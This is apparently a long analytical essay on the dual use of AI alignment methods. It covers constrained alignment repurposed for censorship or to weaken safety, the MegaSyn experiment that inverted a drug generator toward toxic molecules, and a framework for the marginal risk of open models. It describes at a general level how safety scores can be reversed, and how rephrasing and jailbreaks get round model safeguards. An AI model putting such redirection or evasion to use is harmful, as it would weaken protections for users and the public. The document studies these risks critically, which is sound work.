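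Safety is already hard to distinguish from suppression in the materials that researchers use. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers for harmlessness, they gave it a list of 14 subjects to consider. Most are subjects like child abuse, terrorism and theft, but one is controversial topics and politics, where the judge should check whether the model "skillfully avoids or neutrally handles" the discussion. A model that never talked about politics would do well on that item. This is a reasonable standard for a shop's chatbot, and nobody meant it as censorship. But a government that wanted to keep a subject out of conversation could interpret an existing category of harm more broadly instead of inventing a new one.

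Censorship is also harder to notice than a loss of safety. A model that has become less safe will do badly on the usual tests because it gives harmful answers to harmful questions, but a censored model may do very well because those tests count a refusal as harmless. Tests of needless refusal, such as XSTest, can catch some censorship, but only if they include questions about the forbidden subject.

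### Serving bad aims well

An alignment method can also do harm when it works as intended. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop models from agreeing to disguised versions of harmful requests that they refuse in plain words. Its method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), groups different versions of the same request. Some versions, such as multiple-choice questions, have answers that a computer can check. Others are open-ended, so another model judges the answers, which is less reliable. AIR penalises the model when its behaviour on the open-ended versions differs from its behaviour on the checkable ones, and it fixes the checkable results as the standard so that the model can't close the gap by getting worse at them. Wang and colleagues report a 33% gain in consistency on unfamiliar prompts.

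Wang and colleagues warn that robust constraints like those AIR produces could also enforce "malicious or biased objectives", though they think the benefits are greater. The warning matters more for AIR than for most methods because people often get around a censored model by rephrasing the question, and AIR is designed to prevent this. It helped in their tests on safety, moral reasoning and school mathematics. None of these tests involved a malicious objective, but success in such different areas suggests that the technique doesn't depend much on what the model is supposed to be consistent about.

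*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) raises the broader concern that progress in alignment could make it easier to build capable models, which people then misuse. This is ordinary misuse and doesn't require repurposing anything. *ThinkSafe* (2026), on safety training for reasoning models, lists dual use as a possible negative impact, along with needless refusals and a false sense of security.

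Developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique that is easy to add and does little damage to a model's abilities, and the same qualities would presumably attract anyone who wanted to give a model bad values. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) discusses the "safety tax", which is the extra complexity and lost ability that come with a safety technique. Researchers try to lower this tax so that developers will adopt their techniques. The technique in that paper adds synthetic documents to the pre-training data, needs no new algorithm, and has only a marginal effect on general abilities.

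### Why the mathematics allows it

All of these warnings depend on the fact that the training algorithm's only information about what "safe" means is a number or label for each answer. Whatever function the developer uses to assign those numbers or labels therefore defines "safe" during training.

Besides harmfulness and bias, Wachi and colleagues suggest diversity, which they would measure by the model's entropy, or how evenly the model spreads probability over possible answers. They use entropy as the safety function even though it is unrelated to harm. Huang and colleagues, who compute the multiplier before training, also let the developer choose the "safety properties of interest".

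*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest case. Its method, HC-RLHF, offers a statistical guarantee based on a developer's definition of unsafe behaviour and the largest probability of getting an unsafe model that the developer will accept. The algorithm trains a model on one part of the data under a deliberately pessimistic limit, then tests it on held-out data. If the algorithm can't show with enough confidence that the average harm is within the limit, it returns no model. In 30 trials with an allowed failure rate of 10%, it never returned an unsafe model.

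But the developer defines what counts as "unsafe" here. Chittepu and colleagues mention that the same framework can also guarantee fairness. If the definition were bad, the proof would still hold, but it would guarantee the wrong property with high confidence.

The proofs behind these methods require conditions that nearly always hold for a model that can refuse. None of these conditions restricts what the labels may mean.

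Kim and colleagues found a gap between human and automatic ratings of helpfulness, which shows how much depends on the way answers are labeled. In one of their examples, someone frustrated with a pet asks how to abuse it without anyone noticing. One answer gives advice on escaping detection, while another declines and suggests ways to calm down. In the Peking team's data, answers like the second are often labeled "helpful" as well as "safe". Kim and colleagues told their raters to mark it safe but unhelpful, because it doesn't do what the person asked. Both conventions are defensible, but a model trained on one would learn a different idea of help from a model trained on the other, even with the same algorithm and answers.

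Wachi and colleagues' warning about repurposing is plausible. It is a sound inference from a formula and needs no unusual assumption, but it is not a measurement, and the mathematics can't settle how well such training would work on a real model. SACPO's results departed from its theory in several places, even for the purpose its developers intended. A different safety function would also need its own labels, which a network might learn badly.

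### Ball and Hackemann's argument about censorship

Ball and Hackemann (2026) give the fullest treatment of the subject in *Position*, an ICML paper. In its full title, they accuse the alignment community, in which they include themselves, of "Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit". They argue that earlier work on AI risk mostly discusses AI systems in general or documents censorship in particular models, whereas they examine the alignment methods, which they call "purpose-agnostic tools".

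Ball and Hackemann start from a common definition of alignment, making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and ask whose intentions and values those are. The technique developers use to train models to withhold bomb-making instructions can also make a model withhold information about a historical event or a political opinion. Ball and Hackemann call this censorship and distinguish it from manipulation, in which the model answers, but with distorted facts or a hidden slant. Manipulation is harder to notice because the user gets a normal-looking reply.

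Since all alignment suppresses or changes some output, they need a way to tell misuse from legitimate use. They count an application as misuse if it meets either of two conditions:

- It violates internationally recognised human rights, including the freedoms of expression, thought and access to information in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948.
- It serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users, who can't see the decisions or do anything about them.

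They acknowledge that societies disagree about the line between free speech and punishable hate speech. The two conditions are meant to identify cases that qualify even under a strict definition.

The human-rights condition clearly covers a government that hides a massacre, but the condition about private interests is harder to apply. Companies make most decisions about their models out of users' sight and partly for profit, so whether a decision meets the condition depends almost entirely on what counts as being at the users' expense. A company that trained its chatbot to praise the company's products might or might not meet it.

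The test also leaves out much of what worried Wachi and colleagues, such as a fraudster who retrains a downloaded model to be less safe. The fraudster isn't a powerful actor with billions of users and needn't interfere with anyone's freedom of expression. Ball and Hackemann deliberately exclude such people and focus on governments and the companies that train large models, because people who fine-tune those models afterwards have fewer resources and less reach. This makes sense for censorship, since a censored model matters only if many people rely on it, but a model made less safe can do damage with a single user.

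### Three places to intervene

Ball and Hackemann compare three stages at which someone can control what a model says. Their ratings, slightly reworded, are:

| | Filtering the pre-training data | Post-training alignment | Control while the model is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pre-training pipeline | Model weights | Running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
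| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of changing it | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Filtering the training data is the most expensive and thorough method. A developer can remove particular facts with keyword lists or blocked websites, and broader viewpoints with a trained classifier. The model can't give anyone the information that was removed unless later training or the user supplies it.

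Constrained alignment belongs in the middle column. Whoever runs post-training chooses the preference data, selects and instructs the annotators, and trains the reward model, so they can favour one ideology at several points. Methods that train from written guidelines, such as Constitutional AI, are even more flexible, because rewriting a principle takes less work than collecting new preferences. These changes stay in the weights, but they are shallower than those made by altering the pre-training data. Further training can remove them, and clever prompts can get round them.

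At the last stage, the provider can put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation, or run a separate classifier that blocks certain questions and answers. These measures don't change the model's weights. They cost little, and the provider can adjust them within minutes if someone complains.

The ratings are Ball and Hackemann's judgments rather than measurements. The rating for post-training looks a little high for small models, since SafeDPO took only 23 minutes on a machine with 16 chips, but it is more reasonable for the largest commercial models.

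### Evidence from governments and companies

Much of the evidence that Ball and Hackemann collect comes from China. In August 2023, the country's internet regulator enacted rules that require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values" and forbid content that threatens national unity or the authority of the government. According to reports they cite, the regulator also has companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing whether a model's answers are "safe", and another 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ordinary safety work also uses lists of things a model must not answer, but here the list has been extended to politics. This is very close to the misuse that the first version of the SafeDPO paper describes.

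They also find control at the other two stages. Chinese companies filter problematic material out of their training data, and the Communist Party's official newspaper has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training local models. *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it. Observers have reported similar behaviour from DeepSeek's chatbot.

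Influence over training data can affect other models without anyone intending it. Researchers have found that Western models also give censored answers when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, and Ball and Hackemann attribute this to the government's influence on the Chinese text available for training. This isn't a misuse of alignment, because the Western developers didn't set out to censor anything, and better alignment might even correct the problem.

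Ball and Hackemann's main corporate example is xAI, Elon Musk's firm. Musk announced that he would "fix" answers from its chatbot, Grok, that he disagreed with. Grok's tone then changed, and it later promoted claims of a white genocide in South Africa. The changes apparently came from the system prompt. One instruction, to be more "politically incorrect", led to antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler. Ball and Hackemann also cite the Trump administration's pressure on American companies to remove instructions about diversity. They cite reports that Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran have tried to influence models or build their own.

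These cases are good evidence that governments and owners already use the controls on language models for political ends, but much weaker evidence about training methods. Most come from journalism and reports on internet freedom, whose writers can see what a chatbot does but seldom how its developer trained it. None of the sources identifies a constrained method, and Grok's case apparently involved no training. The Chinese refusal lists are the best evidence about post-training, but any alignment method, including much older ones, could use them.

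Ball and Hackemann think the danger is growing. In a survey of six countries, the share of people who use generative AI every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, and looking for information was the most common use. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, supply the models. By one index, the average level of liberal democracy in the world has fallen to its 1985 level.

They also describe how one country's censorship could reach users everywhere. A company that wants to sell in a large market with strict rules might apply those rules to all its users, because separate versions for each region cost more. They cite the precedent of Google and others censoring products to enter the Chinese market. But Google's censored search engine was a separate service for China, so the precedent shows that companies will comply, but not that the restrictions spread.

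### Their remedies, and why they would not stop alignment research

Ball and Hackemann don't think anyone can eliminate the potential for misuse, so their proposals aim to make misuse rarer and less damaging. They want developers to disclose their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. This would extend the European Union's AI Act, which already requires some disclosure to authorities.

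Disclosure fails when the law can't reach the developer or when the state is the censor. For those cases, they want standard tests that outsiders can run without the developer's help. Existing tests of political bias mostly cover one country or only the left-right scale, and tests of censorship focus on narrow areas such as Chinese politics. Broader tests would let users check which values a model has and what it leaves out, an aim they call "verifiable alignment".

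They also want many competing models, because information about a model is of little use to someone who has no alternative. No single model will be neutral, they argue, but a range of models can come close, as a range of newspapers does. They also want the public to learn to recognise manipulation, and researchers to think harder about the risks of their own work. They cite an analysis of impact statements from the 2020 NeurIPS conference, which found that most authors engaged superficially and stressed the positive. The statements in SACPO, SafeDPO and the other papers are better than nothing, but few of them would change that assessment.

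These remedies work much better against censorship than against making a model less safe. Someone who notices that a chatbot avoids a subject can switch to a different chatbot, and a good test helps them know when to switch. A person who wants an unsafe model isn't being deceived and has no wish to switch. A wide choice of models may even help that person, if some of them have open weights.

Ball and Hackemann call alignment methods a censor's toolkit, but they oppose stopping the research. They cite reported suicides linked to missing or faulty alignment, and the help that models without safeguards could give criminals and terrorists. They expect alignment to become more necessary as AI systems act with less human oversight, because a misaligned system could then do harm directly.

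They take the opposing view seriously. A libertarian might argue that adults should decide for themselves what to read, and that nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for extremist pamphlets. On this view, jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, help protect freedom, much as virtual private networks let people get around internet censorship. This is awkward for research like AIR, because a method that makes safeguards hold against every rewording would block whatever the developer had told the model to refuse, whether the user was a would-be bomb-maker or a student asking about Tiananmen Square.

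Others may think the danger is exaggerated. Governments can censor without alignment methods, as China has done by banning foreign models. In democracies, courts and laws restrain both governments and companies. Ball and Hackemann reply that such laws work only where states are willing and able to enforce them, and that many countries have no such laws. In the United States, the Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering censorship, but its free speech protections might also cover a company that slants its own model.

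### Is this true of any general tool?

If a method is dual-use merely because someone could give it a bad goal, then so is almost everything in machine learning, including the algorithms used to train neural networks. NeurIPS's guidance for authors, which appears in the checklist of *ThinkSafe*, treats this generality as a reason not to require a warning. A paper that improves an image generator may reasonably mention deepfakes, but a paper on a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not mention that it could help people make deepfakes faster.

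The objection is strong when applied to the formulas. Lagrange multipliers are more than two centuries old, and anyone with two scores can decide how to weigh them. Read literally, Wachi and colleagues' warning would apply to most of the papers they cite. They tell readers that the idea is general, but not who would misuse it or what those people would need or gain.

Constrained alignment is somewhat more specific than a generic optimiser, though, because it aims to move one quality of a model to a chosen level while giving up as little as possible of another. Researchers also release labelled answers, trained scorers, working code and finished models, which take money and labour to produce. The objection is weakest against these materials, particularly when their content is itself harmful. *Dialectics of Alignment* publishes its method but not its unsafe weights, which is about the right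 place to draw the line.

The objection mostly fails against Ball and Hackemann. Their case depends on a few governments and companies controlling models that hundreds of millions of people use for information, and in that situation alignment methods can do a great deal of damage even if they are ordinary tools. But this also limits the conclusions their paper can support about the methods themselves. Ball and Hackemann don't propose restricting the publication of any technique, and apart from asking researchers to be more candid, they aim their remedies at whoever controls the models.

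## What does the drug-discovery case show, and how far does it apply?

The standard example of a helpful AI tool turned to harm is an experiment that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina, ran with its own software. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company described it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022, with Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The experiment was similar to repurposing an alignment method, which the researchers who warned of that possibility did not try.

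### The experiment

Every two years, experts meet at a Swiss conference to consider how new science could affect the control of chemical and biological weapons. The organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to talk about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* dates the request to 2020, but Craig's *Widely Available AI Could Have Deadly Consequences* dates it to spring 2021. The company, which looks for treatments for rare diseases, had no answer ready because its staff had never thought of their work as a security matter.

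The company's generator, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them using predictions from other models. A molecule gains points if it seems likely to act on the intended target and loses points if it seems likely to be toxic. Urbina told Chemistry World that within five minutes of discussing the invitation, he and Ekins realised that a small change would make the software favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them.

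Urbina made the change and left the program running on a 2015 Mac. In under six hours it produced about 40,000 molecules that met the team's chosen score. They included several known chemical weapons, among them VX, a nerve agent that can kill a person with a few grains the size of salt crystals. Many of the rest were new, and the software predicted that some of them would be more toxic than VX.

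According to Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find*, the original training data contained no nerve agents, so the software had not simply copied the known ones it produced. Urbina took this as a sign that the model had learned what matters for this kind of toxicity. That seems a fair inference about the general area the program was searching. The known agents are much weaker evidence about any particular new molecule, because they are the ones that chemists had already found to work.

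Urbina was also struck by how ordinary the exercise felt. The company had previously used MegaSyn to look for medicines that act on the same target as VX, since such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* describes an older overlap between poisons and medicines, in which doctors developed early cancer chemotherapy after researchers studied soldiers exposed to mustard gas. Some of the molecules on the company's list might also have medical uses, so a rule against generating anything that resembles a poison would block some legitimate research.

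### Predictions and weapons

Nobody made or tested any of the 40,000 molecules, and the team did not use software to assess how hard they would be to make. Some accounts do not make clear that the molecules' toxicity was only predicted. For example, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement by Lentzos's university, King's College London, calls them "highly toxic".

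*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of computer-aided cancer research, is more careful. It says the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a generator and how many candidates the search then yields, but didn't show that those candidates are toxic. It adds that the hazard lies in the ease of redirection and doesn't depend on the particular molecules. This is right if "hazard" means the potential to cause harm, as WHO defines it. The risk, however, depends on whether the molecules would work and whether anyone could make them.

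The first reason for doubt is prediction error. In a LessWrong discussion of *Dual use of artificial intelligence powered drug discovery*, a commenter who designs drugs for a living said that current models are good at finding molecules similar to known drugs but much less good at finding better ones. A model has to extrapolate to predict a stronger effect than any in its data, and its predictions become unreliable when it does. The commenter expected the list to contain very few agents much stronger than the best existing ones. Urbina agreed that there would be false positives but still thought there was a real possibility that something on the list was more potent than VX.

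These two views are compatible. If one molecule in a thousand were really more toxic than VX, there would be 40 of them, but nobody could identify those 40 without making and testing a great many.

The second difficulty is making the molecules. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, said in Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) that the list was more like a set of ingredients than a recipe, and that only the equivalent of a top chef with a full kitchen staff could work out how to make them. Scientists in past weapons programmes often failed even to modify existing chemicals. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) adds that a weapon has to meet practical requirements that a toxicity score doesn't measure.

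There is also little reason to want a new agent. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist quoted in The Japan Times (2022), thought that anyone set on causing havoc would save themselves a lot of trouble by using an existing nerve agent. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist who writes about scientific ethics, told Chemistry World that existing chemical weapons are so toxic that more toxic ones might make no real difference. Von Csefalvay notes that the standard antidotes would work just as well against new agents that act in the same way as existing ones.

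The history of attacks by individuals suggests that materials matter more than designs. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Sarin shortcut* (2025) reports that there has been no publicly documented amateur attempt to produce a nerve agent in more than two decades. It attributes this to the policing and scarcity of the necessary chemicals rather than to a lack of chemical knowledge. If that is correct, a program that supplies only designs does not remove the main obstacle, which is obtaining the chemicals.

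"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery", the paper that reported the experiment, addresses some of this. It points out that hundreds of companies around the world make molecules to order, with few checks on whether a new molecule is dangerous. It also warns that software for planning how to make a molecule might help people avoid the starting materials that governments watch. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, concedes that making such molecules isn't trivial but notes that drug-design tools aim for molecules that chemists can actually make. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that quickly producing so many candidates could still speed up a weapons programme.

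How much these replies matter depends on who the attacker is. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, describe harm as the end of a chain in which someone has to choose a method, design a substance, obtain materials, make and purify it, produce enough of it and deploy it. They distinguish attackers by their resources:

- Ordinary people with no special training could perhaps run a program, but would be stuck at the later steps.
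- Committed small groups with some knowledge and equipment could get further. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.
- States could complete the whole chain, but they could also build their own datasets and models, so restrictions on published software would do little to stop them.

A list of new molecules would therefore matter most to someone with a capable laboratory and a particular reason to want an unfamiliar agent. Few people fit that description, and Aum Shinrikyo, the best-known group to have come close, used a nerve agent known for decades. The immediate danger in 2022 was probably small. But most of the sceptics' objections concern obstacles after the design stage, and better planning software or automated laboratories could reduce some of those. Whatever the obstacles, the case showed that a safety predictor can guide a search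 toward harmful molecules.

Von Csefalvay fully accepts that point but thinks it obvious. He writes that anyone who has worked in the field knows that a program for reducing toxicity can also increase it. Shahar Avin, a risk researcher at the University of Cambridge, was less surprised by the result than by how much it shocked drug researchers, because he thought a company with such data should have tried this as a routine test of its own product.

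### What the authors proposed and what they kept secret

According to King's College London, the drug-discovery researchers recommended that scientific conferences discuss misuse and that funding bodies and review boards ask for statements about broader impacts. They wanted universities to teach more ethics, especially to computing students, who may never have encountered the idea of dual use. They also suggested a hotline for reporting people who are developing toxic molecules without a medical purpose, and thought companies should agree on a code of conduct.

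Their most practical proposal was that developers could let people use a model through an application programming interface (API) instead of publishing it for anyone to download. The API accepts requests and returns results while the model stays on the developer's computers. Code and data would be available on request. Ekins told Scientific American that developers could use an API to block the generation of molecules with high predicted toxicity, limit how many molecules a user can generate, and admit only approved users. Ekins and his coauthors took their example from language models. OpenAI at first put people who wanted to use GPT-3 on a waiting list, and it later kept content rules and monitoring in place.

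Connor Coley, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested a compromise in which some models could remain free to use without being open source, so that people couldn't alter the code.

These measures would mostly stop people who can't build such a tool themselves. MegaSyn resembles open-source programs that were already available, so restricting it does little to stop anyone with modest programming skill. Von Csefalvay opposes regulation altogether. He thinks the MegaSyn paper never established that there was a problem to solve, and that alarming headlines could bring rules that hinder medical research without stopping a determined adversary. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers regulation premature until someone shows that the technology makes weapons easier to develop. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, instead criticises the proposals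 as too weak, arguing that good intentions and better training are not enough and that governance has to address the social setting in which scientists work.

The researchers left details of their approach out of the 2022 article, although its reviewers could see them. Once they realised what the list contained, they did no further work to narrow it down. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought this was right because, having shown that the threat was real, they had an obligation not to take it further.

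Urbina encrypted the results and kept them on a computer with no internet connection. In March 2022, staff from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council asked for a briefing, and at the end of it they asked for the data. Ekins refused, and he also refused other scientists who asked. He told Radiolab that handing the list over didn't feel right. His caution is understandable, since a government could make the molecules. But it also meant that people outside the company have had to argue about the quality of the predictions without being able to check them.

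Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues later shared further details of the experiment in *AI in drug discovery* (2023) and compared their experience with that of other scientists who had developed powerful technologies without understanding how people might misuse them.

Urbina found no guidance on misuse for people who apply machine learning to chemistry, and contrasted this with language-model research, where papers on new models sometimes discussed misuse for more than a page. That fairly described some large model releases, but not most papers on alignment methods.

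### Proteins, genomes and research assistants

The debate has since moved from small molecules towards biology. Some models propose new proteins, and others write stretches of DNA. Their output is again only a design, but a laboratory can order the corresponding DNA from a company. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported in 2024 that experts saw these companies as a critical point for stopping misuse. Protein designers agreed, and according to The Decoder, 131 scientists had by then signed an open letter promising, among other things, to buy DNA only from responsible suppliers. The signatories included Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher.

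A team led by Microsoft researchers tested this safeguard and reported the results in *Science* in October 2025. They used protein-design models to produce altered versions of dangerous proteins, on the computer only, and found that the screening software used by DNA suppliers missed many of them. The team told the software's developers before publishing, and after an update the tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. As in the chemistry experiment, nobody made the dangerous products, so the number that would have worked is unknown. The Microsoft team gave its sensitive data to an independent biosecurity organisation, which decides who may see them. This lets other researchers check the work, which Ekins's refusal did not.

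Other developers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models. In February 2025, the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released the genome model Evo 2 with weights that anyone could download. It had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants from the training data, so the model performed poorly on them.

Leaving data out doesn't always work, though. Campbell and colleagues studied models that predict a numerical property of a molecule, such as toxicity. If a developer removes the most toxic molecules from the data, the model can still learn the trend from the rest and extend it. They propose keeping the sensitive entries but adding random errors to them, which makes predictions for highly toxic molecules less accurate. They tested this on artificial data and then on real molecules, using how readily a molecule dissolves in fat as a harmless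 stand-in for toxicity. Adding errors to the descriptions of the molecules scattered the predictions and flattened the trend, while models trained without the sensitive entries could still extrapolate.

Honest users also need accurate predictions of high toxicity, because a drug company that can't recognise a very toxic molecule may go on developing it. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and say that anyone who adds errors has to check how the errors affect accuracy elsewhere. They aim to hinder people with low or moderate resources, since a state could collect its own data.

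AI designs have also begun to work in the laboratory. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using genome models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. These viruses don't infect people, and the team had expert knowledge and a proper laboratory. But the result weakens one argument from 2022, that AI's ideas rarely work in experiments.

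AI research assistants could connect the steps between a design and a product. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (2024) introduces ChemCrow, which combines a language model with chemistry programs. ChemCrow checks safety information before carrying out a task and stops if it classifies the proposed reaction as dangerous. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose and criticise hypotheses. Its default criteria include safety, plausibility, novelty and testability. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that some existing drugs the system suggested acted against leukaemia cells in laboratory tests. Human experts took part throughout and did the experiments.

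Both assistants rely on a built-in safety judgment, which works only as long as the operator does not remove it. *Risks of AI scientists* (2025) therefore recommends combining such alignment with human oversight and feedback from the assistant's environment. The paper did not develop or test attacks on any existing assistant, so its warning, like most warnings about alignment methods, rests on argument rather than experiment.

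Experts worry about what biological AI may make possible but are cautious in their claims about what it can do now. In March 2025, the US National Academies concluded that existing tools could design simple structures such as toxins but not a new virus that could replicate, and that someone would still have to make whatever the tools designed. The bacterial viruses announced six months later have made part of that conclusion out of date. Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Biosciences*, interviewed experts from universities, government and industry, and about three quarters of them were concerned about misuse. The interviews are useful as a record of professional opinion, but they don't measure how much the tools would help an attacker.

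In December 2025, an expert group whose members took part as individuals identified biological design and the automation of research as possible sources of "profound risks" that need international attention (INHR/CNAS, 2025). A US Department of Homeland Security report had already recommended new guidelines for handling sensitive scientific data, according to GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*.

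### Comparing the two cases

Constrained alignment resembles the drug generator in some ways and differs from it in others:

| | Drug generator | Constrained alignment |
|---|---|---|
| What the score combines | Predicted activity and predicted toxicity | Helpfulness and safety |
| Cost of one run | Under six hours on a 2015 Mac | Under an hour on 1 to 16 specialised chips, for small models |
| What the run produces | A list of candidate molecules | A working language model |
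| What must happen before harm | Production, testing and use of a substance | For some harms, only use of the model |
| Who has the data and software | Mostly public; the company owned the generator | Public for open-weight models; companies keep the strongest models |
| The danger | Poisoning | Anything the safety labels cover |
| Did its makers test a harmful aim? | Yes, on a computer | No |

The two cases are most similar in their scores. The combined score that Liu and colleagues used for language models is helpfulness minus a weighted cost for harm. MegaSyn's normal score likewise goes up with useful activity and down with predicted toxicity. In both fields, people built the harm predictor to avoid harm, and it is useful only if it recognises harm well. The chemistry experiment therefore makes Wachi and colleagues' warning about SACPO more believable. It is an actual case in which a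 predictor built for safety could guide a search towards danger while the score still rewarded useful activity.

The two procedures use their scores differently, however. MegaSyn searches for individual molecules, and a weapons designer would need only one that works, even if most of the list were worthless. Alignment training changes a model's behaviour over a wide range of prompts, and someone using the model needs a usable answer to a particular request. A few alarming answers among thousands of poor ones would be of little value. So the chemists' 40,000 candidates aren't evidence of how reliably a retrained language model would behave.

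Both kinds of run are cheap only because they build on work other people have already done. MegaSyn relied on public records of what known molecules do in the body, which laboratories had gathered over many years. Alignment runs of 20 minutes start from models that took far more computing to pre-train, and they use labels that people spent months producing. The price of a run is unlikely to deter anyone, but a person who tried one would not necessarily get the result they wanted.

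Both groups of researchers meant well. The chemists overlooked the potential for misuse for years, but they ran an experiment once the organizers of a security conference asked them about it. Alignment researchers mention misuse more readily but have mostly written only a sentence about it instead of running experiments.

The largest difference between the two cases is how much more work is needed to turn the output into harm. Someone with a list of toxic molecules still needs materials, a laboratory and the skill to make them, whereas a fraudulent letter or abusive message is ready to use once the model has written it. The sceptics' best arguments about the drug generator therefore don't apply to harms such as fraud and abuse, though they do apply to a language model's advice about making a physical weapon, because the reader faces the same shortage of materials and skills. Making the model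 more or less safe changes how easily that person gets information, but not the later steps in the chain that Campbell and colleagues describe.

The ease of copying a model further widens the gap between the two cases. If one skilled person retrains an open-weight model and posts it online, attackers with no training in machine learning can download and use it. Someone could also post a list of molecules, but each attacker would still have to work out how to make them.

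Errors are also easier to detect in text, because anyone can read a model's reply and see whether it is abusive or would make a convincing scam. Checking whether an untested molecule is as toxic as predicted would require dangerous and unethical experiments. Technical advice is an exception, because it may look expert and still be wrong. Language models also have a similar extrapolation problem. When Bai and colleagues trained a model hard against one reward model, a second reward model began to disagree with the first about the model's answers.

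The Peking University team has published preference data with safety labels, and many capable models have open weights, so someone who wants to repurpose an alignment method needs no one's permission. The same was largely true in chemistry, where public data and open-source software would have let others build something like MegaSyn. But governments and suppliers can monitor the chemicals even if everyone has the design software. With language models, the main thing anyone can withhold is the weights, and companies do withhold those of the strongest models. Ekins's proposal for an API therefore suits a closed language model very well, which is natural because the idea came from language models, but it comes too late for a model whose weights are already open.

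The danger is also far less specific for alignment. VX-like molecules belong to a known class of weapon that an international treaty bans, and toxicologists can say what a lethal dose is. Derek Lowe could answer the chemists in a sentence because the existing weapons were well known. In alignment, "less safe" could mean that a model swears at its users, helps with burglary or gives advice on weapons. PKU-SafeRLHF alone covers 19 categories of harm, and a censor could add others that have nothing to do with danger. More people might therefore find a use for a repurposed method, and the risk is hard to estimate because the likely users, the damage and the existing alternatives differ from one category to the next.

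Urbina and Ekins ran their experiment, whereas the alignment warnings are inferred from the form of the methods. The chemists' result is therefore better evidence about redirection, even though none of the molecules was tested. Avin's advice that developers routinely test their own products for misuse may not carry over as easily to alignment research. Urbina's test produced a file of predictions that a well-equipped laboratory would still have had to turn into substances. An alignment researcher whose test succeeded would have a working model with its safety reduced, and would have to keep it from leaking.

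## How much would a repurposed method add to existing misuse?

The marginal risk of a repurposed alignment method is the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. A method that can produce a dangerous model may add little risk if an equally dangerous model is already easy to get. Marginal risk depends on what the method is compared with, who would use it, and which defences protect people from the resulting model.

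### A framework from the debate about open models

Most work on marginal risk concerns the release of open-weight models, not the publication of training methods. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a framework for it when researchers and governments were arguing over whether companies should release powerful models openly. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

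1. identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
2. describe how large the risk already is without open models;
3. describe the defences that already exist;
4. give evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences;
5. consider how easily people could defend against the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Phishing, in which fraudsters send emails that seem to come from a bank or an employer, shows why the defences matter. An open model can write such emails, but spam filters can catch them whether a person or a program wrote them.

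Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of criminals finding flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. But they found that open models added considerably to the risk of sexual images being made of real people without their consent. Image-editing software had made such images possible for years, but people could adapt open models to depict a particular person, and once someone shared an adapted model, others needed no skill to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in its second update, describes modified open image models as the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

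Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse, against the six steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. They concluded that these six studies could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a similar view in the same year. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the agency found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government prepare to monitor them and act as they improved.

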